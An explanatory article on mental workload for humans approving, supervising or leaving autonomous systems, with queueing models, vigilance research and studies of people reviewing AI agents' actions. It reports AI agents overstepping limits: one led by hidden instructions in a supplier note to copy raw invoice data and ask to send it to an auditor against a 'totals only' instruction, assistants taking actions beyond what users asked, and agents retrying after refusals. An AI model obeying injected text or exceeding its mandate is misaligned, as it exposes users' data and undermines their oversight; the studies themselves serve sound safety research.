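# Human workload in, on and out of the loop, and how to test whether decision-support software is feasible to use

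## The three human roles and the meaning of mental workload

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person directing each step. Some hold an aircraft level or keep a reactor's coolant at the right temperature, while others read medical scans, intercept missiles, or write and run computer code. Nearly all of them leave some work for people, who may have to approve each action, watch the system and step in when it goes wrong, or handle only the cases it cannot. Human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology that studies people working with machines, examines how hard that work is.

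The shift in the work began long before today's AI. *Operator Workload* (Lysaght, Hill and colleagues, 1989), a review for the US Army, described soldiers who did more planning and monitoring than in the past, while computers did the calculating and people continually checked for failures. Decision-support tools, meaning software that gathers, ranks, explains or recommends so that a person can decide, remove some work and create some of their own. The question for any such design is therefore whether a person can do the job well and dependably with a given combination of role, tool and time limit.

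### One valve, three roles

A chemical tank can burst if its pressure climbs too high, and software can shut the valve that feeds it. An engineer could set up that software in three ways.

With the operator **in the loop**, the software detects the rise in pressure and displays a request to shut the valve, which stays open until the operator approves. With the operator **on the loop**, the software shuts the valve by itself and sounds a chime, and the operator can reopen it. In **fully autonomous operation**, the valve may shut while the control room is empty. People still have work to do: an engineer chooses the pressure limit beforehand, a technician gets a call if the valve sticks, and someone reads the log afterward.

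The roles differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is in the loop, the tank keeps filling. If the operator is on the loop, the valve shuts anyway. When humans are out of the loop, no operator is on duty.

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define the roles similarly for aircraft and spacecraft, but call the last one "out of the loop". They think approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Supervision suits work that may move too fast for human decisions, and leaving the person out may suit a craft that cannot communicate regularly with its operator. Approval also requires, they say, that actions come slowly enough for the person to know the state of the system and evaluate each recommendation. An operator who gets a valve request every four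 seconds and approves them all is probably not doing that.

Staffing is also a reason for organisations to move away from human approval. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that hitting one target with one small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who makes the final decision. Partly for this reason, the paper favours moving people onto the loop.

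### Official wording and everyday usage

The best-known official definitions concern weapons and come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system that leaves operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

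| Role | The valve | Closest term in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Stays open until the operator approves | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| On the loop | Shuts by itself; the operator can reopen it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| Fully autonomous operation | Shuts with nobody watching | Autonomous weapon system, a class that includes the supervised kind |

The match is only approximate. The department counts a supervised weapon as autonomous because it needs no further human input, even if someone is standing by to stop it. A plant engineer may use "autonomous" to mean a system with much less supervision.

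The US Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It does not require a human in the loop. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in department policy. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks". Approving each shot is impractical in these attacks because there is too little time for each decision or too many threats arrive at once.

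The 2023 wording may soon be updated. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for an update within 90 days of 5 June, followed by yearly reviews. That deadline passed in early September, and no new text seems to have come out by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use. Commentators disagree about how much it should change. The 2026 CSIS paper argues that the definition should cover the software that picks targets as well as the drone that hits them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, favours tighter wording and says people routinely confuse the existing terms.

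These terms are no better defined in international law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that states did agree on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, but that "in", "on" and "out of" the loop are not universally agreed legal categories.

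Other fields use these terms differently. In machine learning, a "human in the loop" is often someone who labels examples or corrects outputs to improve a model, and who may never see the finished system in use. Simulation engineers use the phrase for any test that includes a live person, which is also what Lysaght and colleagues mean by "operator-in-the-loop". In research on pilots, "out of the loop" usually describes someone who has lost track of what the automation is doing, even while sitting at the controls.

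### Four stages where a machine can help

A single label for a whole system hides a good deal. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a finer description in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate separately:

1. **Gathering information.** The software reads the pressure sensors and picks which readings to display.
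2. **Analysing it.** The software works out the trend and forecasts when the tank will pass its limit.
3. **Choosing an action.** The software compares shutting the valve with opening a relief vent, and recommends one.
4. **Carrying it out.** A motor turns the valve.

Within each stage the machine can have more or less authority. For the choice of action, the three researchers used a ten-level scale based on 1978 work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, as with the in-the-loop valve. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person, like the valve with the chime. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if its own rules call for it, and at level 10 it acts without regard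 to the person. These top levels merge gradually into fully autonomous operation. Where the boundary falls is a matter of judgement, because a notice after the event counts as supervision only if the person can still undo something.

The operator's role can change from stage to stage because their authority can differ at each one. Suppose the valve software discards readings from any sensor it classes as faulty, and the operator can restore them. The operator is then on the loop for gathering information and in the loop for shutting the valve. The operator approves closures based on readings that the software has already filtered, so even a careful operator can give the wrong answer if the software has discarded readings from the only working sensor.

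Weapons policy permits this kind of split, in which automation can act both before and after the human decision. Under the Department of Defense definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

The split can also be reversed, with people choosing the place and leaving the choice of object to software. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone strike killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India, a *New York Times* investigation found that human operators directed the drone towards the station and that AI on board then selected the specific target, apparently propane tanks. Whether a human was in the loop therefore has no single answer.

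Hobbs and Li describe a milder example, a system on the F-16 fighter that leaves the flying to the pilot but takes control to prevent a crash into the ground. It acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up, so there is no time for anyone to approve the manoeuvre. By 2023 the system had been credited with saving 13 pilots.

Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much a machine does overall, counting both the stages it covers and its authority at each. A higher degree usually makes routine work easier but leaves people less able to take over when the automation fails.

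### Task load, mental workload and performance

Three ideas are easily confused. *Task load* is the work a situation presents, such as the number of valve requests in an hour. *Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the work takes up. *Performance* is how well the job gets done.

Suppose 20 requests arrive in an hour. An experienced operator who needs one minute for each is busy for 20 minutes, while a newcomer who needs three minutes for each is busy for the whole hour, even though the task load is the same. Busy time doesn't fully measure workload, though, since an hour of easy clicks may tire someone less than ten minutes of diagnosis. Roughly, if the work requires mental capacity *D* and the person has capacity *C* at that moment, workload is *D*/*C* and spare capacity is *C* − *D*. No instrument measures either quantity directly, so the ratio is more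 useful for thinking about workload than for calculating it.

Capacity also varies, so a tired operator can have less of it to meet the same demand. In *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) treat workload, fatigue, stress and mind wandering as four mental states that affect people's performance with visual displays.

Performance is a poor guide to workload because people compensate for higher demands by working harder. Two operators may both handle every request correctly, one with plenty of spare capacity and the other near their limit. The difference shows when a second tank starts to overheat. Lysaght and colleagues express this with a "performance envelope", which they illustrate with the operating limits of a vehicle. Workload determines the operator's current position inside the envelope, and an engineer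 most needs to know how close that position is to the edge.

### Why capacity runs out

One limit is working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to around four. An item can be a whole pattern, which is how experts work within this limit. An experienced plant operator may see one familiar fault where a trainee sees five separate numbers.

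The store also empties quickly. In a 1959 experiment by Lloyd and Margaret Peterson, people tried to remember three consonants while counting backwards aloud, which stopped them from rehearsing. After 18 seconds they recalled only about one in ten of the strings. An operator who reads a pressure, answers the phone and turns back to the screen is in much the same position, unless the display keeps the earlier reading in view.

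A second limit concerns doing two things at once. Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that people draw on several partly separate pools of capacity, and that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same one. The pools differ in several ways:

- by sense, with seeing separate from hearing;
- by type of material, with words separate from spatial layout;
- by stage, with perceiving and thinking separate from responding.

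Within vision, the theory also separates the focused sight needed for reading from the peripheral sight that helps people stay oriented. Reading a recommendation interferes badly with watching a camera feed because both need focused sight. A tone would interfere less, but a spoken alert is a poor choice for someone already on the phone. Responses can also conflict, since a person can't type a report and adjust a control with the same hand at the same time.

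Two tasks can interfere with each other even when they use different senses. David Strayer and William Johnston found in 2001 that people in a simulated driving task missed about twice as many traffic signals while talking on a phone, and that a hands-free phone was no better than a handheld one. Both tasks required thought, and multiple resource theory can account for the interference because it holds that perceiving and thinking draw on a common pool of resources. Other psychologists, notably Harold Pashler, argue for a stricter limit, in which people choose a response for only one task at a time and the second decision waits. Both views predict a delay when an operator faces two valve requests at once, but they differ on whether better interface design could remove it.

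### Situation awareness

Workload is the mental effort the job requires of the operator. Researchers call the operator's understanding of what is going on "situation awareness", and workload does not measure it. Mica Endsley's 1995 account divides situation awareness into three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. The valve operator might see that the pressure is 8 bar, realise that this is high for a half-full tank, and expect it to reach the limit in about four minutes.

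An operator's workload and awareness do not always rise and fall together. A very busy operator may know exactly what the plant is doing, while a relaxed one may have no idea because the software has handled everything for an hour. Low workload therefore does not prove that an operator is supervising well. The Department of Defense requires weapon interfaces to give transparent feedback on system status and to be readily understandable, for instance by making clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. This feedback supports awareness, but reading it still takes the operator's attention.

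### Too much and too little

When demand exceeds capacity, people slow down, let tasks queue, skip checks, or fixate on one problem and miss another. These can be sensible ways of coping, and an experienced operator may drop the least important job on purpose. They cause problems when the dropped job turns out to matter or the delay uses up the available time.

Too little work does harm as well. Mark Young and Neville Stanton reported an experiment in 2002 in which people drove a simulator with different amounts of automation and did a visual puzzle whenever they had attention to spare. As automation took over more of the driving, drivers solved fewer puzzles for each second they spent looking at them. Young and Stanton concluded that capacity itself (*C* in the notation above) shrinks when demand (*D*) is low, which would leave a person with less capacity than usual in a sudden emergency.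 The drivers may instead have relaxed and made less effort. Either way, a person supervising a quiet system is not ready to take over at full strength.

Textbooks often draw the relationship between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with the best performance at moderate workload. The curve is a useful warning against both too little and too much work, but it gives no universal target because the right amount varies with the person, the task and the hour of the shift.

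### "Cognitive load" in the classroom

Engineers and designers often use "cognitive load" to mean mental workload. In the psychology of learning, the term has a narrower meaning that comes from John Sweller's research in the 1980s on how students solve problems. Sweller's theory concerns the demands a lesson makes on working memory. It distinguishes between the load caused by the difficulty of the material and the load added by poor presentation. Later versions included a third kind, the effort of building lasting knowledge.

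A teacher judges load by what the student can do next week, so some effort is worth keeping. A control-room engineer mostly wants to know whether the operator can cope now, with enough capacity left to handle a surprise. A tool that always names the faulty sensor could therefore satisfy the engineer but not the teacher, because it deprives a trainee of the practice in diagnosis that they will need when the tool is wrong.

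## In the loop: approving every action

An operator in the loop has to answer every request, including the obviously fine ones that someone with a veto could let pass. The workload therefore depends on how many requests arrive and how long each takes to answer properly.

### What one approval involves

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a case involving an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by operating other software. A user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the outside auditor summary totals only. Partway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A correct answer takes six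 steps:

1. **Notice the request.** The user sees the prompt and leaves whatever they were doing.
2. **Recover the context.** They recall the "totals only" instruction and what the agent has done since.
3. **Check the evidence.** They open the file, or trace where its contents came from.
4. **Compare the options.** They could send the file, refuse, or ask for a new one with only the totals.
5. **Decide.**
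6. **Record the decision.** They click a button and perhaps write down a reason.

Software usually enforces the first step and the last two, because the agent waits until someone clicks and a log records the answer. Nothing enforces the middle three, and the log looks the same without them, so they are the steps reviewers can most easily skip when requests pile up. Comparing options is probably the first step they drop, since a prompt with only "approve" and "deny" buttons hides the third option.

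Recovering the context also takes a lot of effort. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions while anticipating what could go wrong. They say current interfaces are not designed to support that load.

Some approval prompts make checking nearly impossible because they show a command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files to the user's review, and in 31 of those the prompt was uninformative.

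Hossain and colleagues tested how much workload better evidence adds. They split 80 volunteers among four interfaces and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They measured workload with a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| What the reviewer saw | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
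| A short description of the action | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 27.3 |
| The description and the exact command details | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 31.6 |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 43.0 |

Reviewers with the full log approved far fewer unsafe requests than those with the short description, but took more than twice as long and reported a much higher workload. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the interface that rearranged them cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

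### Utilisation and the queue

Utilisation is the fraction of working time a person is busy. If λ requests arrive per hour and each takes *h* hours on average, then over *T* hours λ*T* requests arrive and need λ*Th* hours of work. Dividing by *T* gives

utilisation ρ = λ × *h*

For the two valve operators with 20 requests an hour, utilisation is 33% for the experienced one and 100% for the newcomer.

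Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so a queue forms well before the operator is busy 100% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a study of operators managing several drones, assumes that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a second request has to wait.

Queueing theory gives the average time *W* from a request's arrival to its completion. Suppose there are *L* unfinished requests on average, including the one the operator is working on. A new request has to wait for those *L*, which take *h* each, and then needs its own *h*:

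*W* = *Lh* + *h*

In the long run, the number of unfinished requests equals the arrival rate times the time each one stays, so *L* = λ*W*. This rule is called Little's law. Substituting it gives *W* = λ*hW* + *h*, and since λ*h* is ρ,

*W* = *h* / (1 − ρ)

For an operator who needs one minute per request, the formula gives the following results.

| Utilisation | Requests per hour | Average time to completion | Part spent waiting |
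|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 70% | 42 | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 80% | 48 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 90% | 54 | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |

At 50%, 80% and 90% utilisation, completing a request takes 2, 5 and 10 times the handling time. Raising the load from 48 requests an hour (80% utilisation) to 54 (90%) doubles the completion time.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

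- Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- One person handles them one at a time and finishes each before starting the next.
- Handling times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones. In technical terms, they follow an exponential distribution.
- No request expires or gives up.
- The operator works at the same pace however long the queue is.
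- Utilisation stays below 100%, and the period is long enough for averages to settle.

If every request took the same time, the average wait would halve, and a request at 90% utilisation would take an average of 5.5 handling times to complete instead of 10. Bursts of requests make the wait longer. If agents stop until they get an answer, a person approving the work of three agents never has more than three requests outstanding. Part of the effect of overload is then that agents sit idle.

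The formula also leaves out the time before the operator notices a request. Cummings and Mitchell treat this as a separate delay caused by lost situation awareness. When they added all the waiting times to a model of drone control, the number of drones one person could handle fell by up to 67%, and lost awareness was the largest cause.

### Is there a limit at 70%?

Engineers often use 70% utilisation as a ceiling. The best-known evidence comes from a 2007 experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight to urgent targets, while also doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a significant drop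 in performance. They also pointed to similar declines among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) describes earlier simulations that pointed to the same region. In these simulations, from 1978, air traffic controllers' average delays rose rapidly between 65% and 75% utilisation. Over that range the queue formula predicts a rise from 2.9 to 4 handling times. In the formula, delay grows faster as utilisation rises, with no threshold at 70%.

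Lee and colleagues' own results are also evidence against a sharp threshold. They trained 28 students on a simplified air traffic task in which each new aircraft needed a speed setting that would avoid a collision. They varied the lengths of work periods and breaks to produce utilisation levels between about 33% and 90%. The probability of an error rose linearly with utilisation, from roughly 28% at the lowest level to 36% at the highest. The effect seemed to reset after each break, even though breaks lasted only 8 to 30 seconds. Each session lasted under 20 minutes, so we can infer little about an eight-hour shift.

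Jones and Guerlain (2004) also could not confirm earlier estimates of how many missiles one person can manage. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, they gave 42 university students the same loads of 8, 12 and 16 missiles. This does not refute the Navy result, because the participants were students rather than sailors and some used a new decision aid. It does make 70% look more like a sensible planning figure than a law of human performance.

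Busy people also become slower to turn to the next task. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested 74 people and found that higher utilisation went with longer delays in switching attention. Adding this relationship to their simulation made it match the participants' results more closely. The simple queue formula, which keeps the operator's pace constant, would be too optimistic when operators slow down in this way.

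The people in these experiments were steering vehicles and aircraft, not approving actions. The queueing logic still applies because one person's attention is the bottleneck in both cases. The 70% figure may not apply, because an approver has an easy way to avoid falling behind.

### Quicker reviews under pressure

An approver can keep up with almost any number of requests by spending less time on each. Suppose a careful review takes 60 seconds and 90 requests arrive every hour. Reviewing them all carefully would require an impossible 150% utilisation. If the operator spends 32 seconds on each request, utilisation is 80% and the queue stays manageable. A manager who calculates utilisation from the log will conclude that the desk is adequately staffed. Designers therefore need to judge feasibility by how long a careful review takes, which may be much longer than the time people currently spend.

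Poor prompts can hide the problem in the same way. If we treat Hossain and colleagues' median times as averages, a reviewer handling 80 requests an hour would be busy about 36% of the time with the short description and about 86% with the full log. The short description takes less time to review but leads to more unsafe approvals.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction contained conflicting goals or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the problem and so did not stop the automation, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the problem was in how the automation would carry out the instruction, which they could find only by checking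 its detailed plan.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents as part of their everyday work. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews, they found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. The median time between submission and review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers think the code spent longer waiting for review and that reviewers spent less time inspecting it.

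This is suggestive, but it does not establish that growing queues caused the lighter scrutiny. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period, so reviewers may have been responding sensibly to better code. There was also little relationship between longer waits and higher approval. However, proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Reviewers do seem to have changed how they treated agents' work, whether from habit, pressure or justified trust.

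Refusing a request can also create more work than approving it, because a refusal often brings another prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents try another approach after a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests and did not know whether the agent's new approach still respected the limit. The study also warns that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or need to keep moving, so software should be careful about treating repeated approval as a preference.

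People can also stop the requests altogether. Before a small experiment on permission prompts, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed its 16 participants. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. The agent can then take that kind of action without asking, so the user is out of the loop for it, often without having decided that this was safe.

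### Approving the actions of AI agents

Developers of AI agents call the gradual loss of attention *approval fatigue*. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, for its coding agent Claude Code. Early in 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The company may not have counted the same prompts each time, so the two numbers do not prove a trend.

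Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The company used these figures to argue for its own product, an automatic check that replaces most prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but it could also arise because people who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Even so, testers missed the dangerous command so often that such prompts seem unlikely to be a strong safeguard.

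People missed far more in this test than in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where they approved only 55% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt. One likely reason is that half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, and people who rarely see a problem tend to stop looking for one. The prompts, participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap this explains.

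The number of prompts does not fully explain why people approve actions they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on each action individually let through 40% of the actions that went beyond the request. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

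Another group set rules in advance and saw only about 11 prompts on average. When a prompt for one of the seven actions appeared, they approved it 67% of the time. Fewer interruptions did not make them more careful, and choosing the rules themselves may have made them more relaxed.

Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Yan counted any action the task did not require as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who approved each action individually, 30 allowed the call, and many may have found it helpful. Only seven let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, so people were making some distinctions even at eight seconds a decision.

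More time does not help if the reviewer checks the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

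These participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those 65 the checks were generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the fault, but a single test with a charge and an equal refund would. In five cases, people produced evidence that exposed a defect but did not recognise what it meant.

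People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer reviews may have helped, though finding and fixing a defect also takes time. A visible failure seemed to restore attention briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that one success can quickly make people relax again.

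In this experiment people reviewed finished work, while in the other studies they responded to permission prompts for single actions. Reviewing finished work gives people more context and fewer interruptions, but they still have to know what to check. Self-rated programming skill was associated with finding the defects, but experience with AI agents was not.

### How to tell whether approval is careful

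An approval rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer is catching unsafe requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them unsafe. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of the requests. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the unsafe ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were unsafe.

Anthropic found that users refuse only 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, which is a reason to suspect that they pay less attention to the permission prompts. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they have no such reason to refuse a harmless command.

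The most direct test is to plant errors, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewer catches. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers incorrect proposals and blocking the resulting actions. An organisation should also count how many legitimate requests the reviewer refuses, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Ten planted errors are too few for a precise estimate, because a reviewer who catches eight of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

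Other signs are less direct:

- **Review time.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's actions become more complex. The clock should measure active review, because the total time also includes waiting in the queue.
- **Requests for evidence.** A reviewer who stops opening files or asking questions when the stakes rise has probably stopped checking.
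- **Edits and refusals.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* includes both among its measures. A low rate means little by itself, but a falling rate with no improvement in the agent's work is a warning.
- **Later audits.** A second person can re-examine a sample of approved actions and count the mistakes.

Counting clicks and keystrokes is much less useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed the hidden defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. People's confidence barely differed between the defects they fixed and those they missed.

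Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge staff, and that any measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software flags approvals made in under ten seconds can wait until ten seconds have passed.

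## On the loop: watching and stepping in

Putting the operator on the loop removes the queue of requests. The operator must instead watch closely enough to spot the rare bad valve closure without being asked about it, and overrule it before it does harm.

### Why watching is work

Psychologists call sustained watching for rare events *vigilance*. Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of it in the 1940s, prompted by radar operators who missed targets late in their watches. He had people follow a pointer ticking round a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double-length jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour than during it. Researchers have since found this decline in detection, the *vigilance decrement*, in many other tasks. It usually appears within 20 to 30 minutes, and sometimes within five when the signals are hard to detect.

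Detection falls partly because people become more cautious. Someone who has seen nothing for half an hour expects to see nothing and wants stronger evidence before reporting anything, so misses rise and false alarms drop. People also become less able to tell a signal from its background. Encouraging them to report doubtful cases can correct the caution but won't restore that ability.

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that watching is hard mental work and that this, rather than boredom, explains why detection falls. Researchers had earlier thought that watching took little mental effort and that detection fell because people became less alert. Ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain pointed to a change in mental resources that accompanied the fall in performance. People also became less engaged and more distressed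 during vigilance tasks, especially harder ones. Grier and colleagues (2003) likewise link the high workload of such tasks to a shrinking capacity to process information.

The dispute is still open. Helton and Russell (2015) describe it as one between an underload theory, based on monotony, and an overload theory, based on limited resources, with some researchers looking for a compromise. If monotony is the problem, the operator in a quiet control room needs more to do, but if watching uses up capacity, extra tasks make things worse. A break should help under either theory, so rotating people off the watch is the safer recommendation.

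The argument that watching takes effort looks stronger for laboratory tasks with faint signals, where the watcher can't safely look away. Someone supervising a nearly perfect machine can usually look away or think about something else without harm.

### The wandering mind

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether people's minds wander more when the machine is more reliable. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised a simulated drone for about 50 minutes on each of two days. In each session the autopilot had to steer past 67 groups of obstacles. It chose the wrong side 27 times (40%) on one day and five times (7%) on the other. Participants clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre, and pressed another button to dive if the drone was about to hit something. About every two minutes, they answered a short questionnaire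 about where their attention had just been.

People trusted the reliable autopilot more than the unreliable one, rating them 3.8 and 2.9 out of 5, and found the reliable one slightly less demanding. Their minds wandered about equally often with both, but more often as time passed. They reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of their answers during the first ten minutes and 47% during the last ten.

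This doesn't rule out an effect of reliability. The participants were new to the task, and even the better autopilot failed about once every ten minutes, while a real one may run for months without a serious error. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may take longer to develop than their sessions lasted.

When their minds wandered, people also blinked more, had smaller pupils and rated the task as less demanding. A supervisor who reports an easy shift may therefore have stopped paying attention for much of it.

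Participants still caught about nine in ten of the autopilot's errors. An orange circle that appeared around any obstacle the drone was about to hit probably helped. Such a cue can bring back an operator's wandering attention, but only for failures that the software can detect.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Supervision saves staff only if one person can look after several machines. Engineers call the number *fan-out*. A simple formula for it comes from research on robots by Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and others in the early 2000s, and uses two times:

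- **Neglect time (*NT*)** is how long a machine works acceptably with nobody attending to it.
- **Interaction time (*IT*)** is how long a person then needs to deal with it.

A machine that runs alone for *NT* and then gets attention for *IT* completes a cycle in *NT* + *IT*. With *N* machines, the person has to fit *N* interactions into each cycle:

*N* × *IT* ≤ *NT* + *IT*

Dividing both sides by *IT* gives

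*N* ≤ *NT* / *IT* + 1

The extra one is the machine that the person is dealing with while the others run by themselves.

If each inspection drone can fly alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the formula gives 8/2 + 1 = 5 drones for one operator. The operator attends to the first drone from minute 0 to minute 2, the second from minute 2 to minute 4, and so on until finishing the fifth at minute 10. By then the first drone has flown alone for 8 minutes and needs attention again.

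This schedule puts the operator at 100% utilisation and works only if the drones need help strictly in turn. Real drones won't be that regular. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, several drones will sometimes need help at once. Queueing theory has a standard model for this, originally for a mechanic who looks after a set of machines that break down.

Dealing with a drone also takes longer if the operator first has to work out what it has been doing. Hussein and Abbass (2018) report in their review, *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, that people can take a long time to regain awareness of a task after an interruption, and that constant switching slows responses and increases errors. If rebuilding awareness takes one minute, interaction time rises from 2 minutes to 3 and the formula gives 8/3 + 1 = 3.7, so one operator can handle three drones.

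The table combines both effects. It assumes that neglect and interaction times vary widely, with the same exponential pattern as in the approval queue.

| Drones | Average wait, 2-minute interactions | Average wait, with a minute to rebuild awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 4 | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 5 | 2.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

If a drone can tolerate an average wait of two minutes, an operator can supervise four drones when gaining awareness takes no time and three when it takes a minute. The simple formula gave a limit of five. Cummings and Mitchell's simulations of drone control included more sources of delay than this example does.

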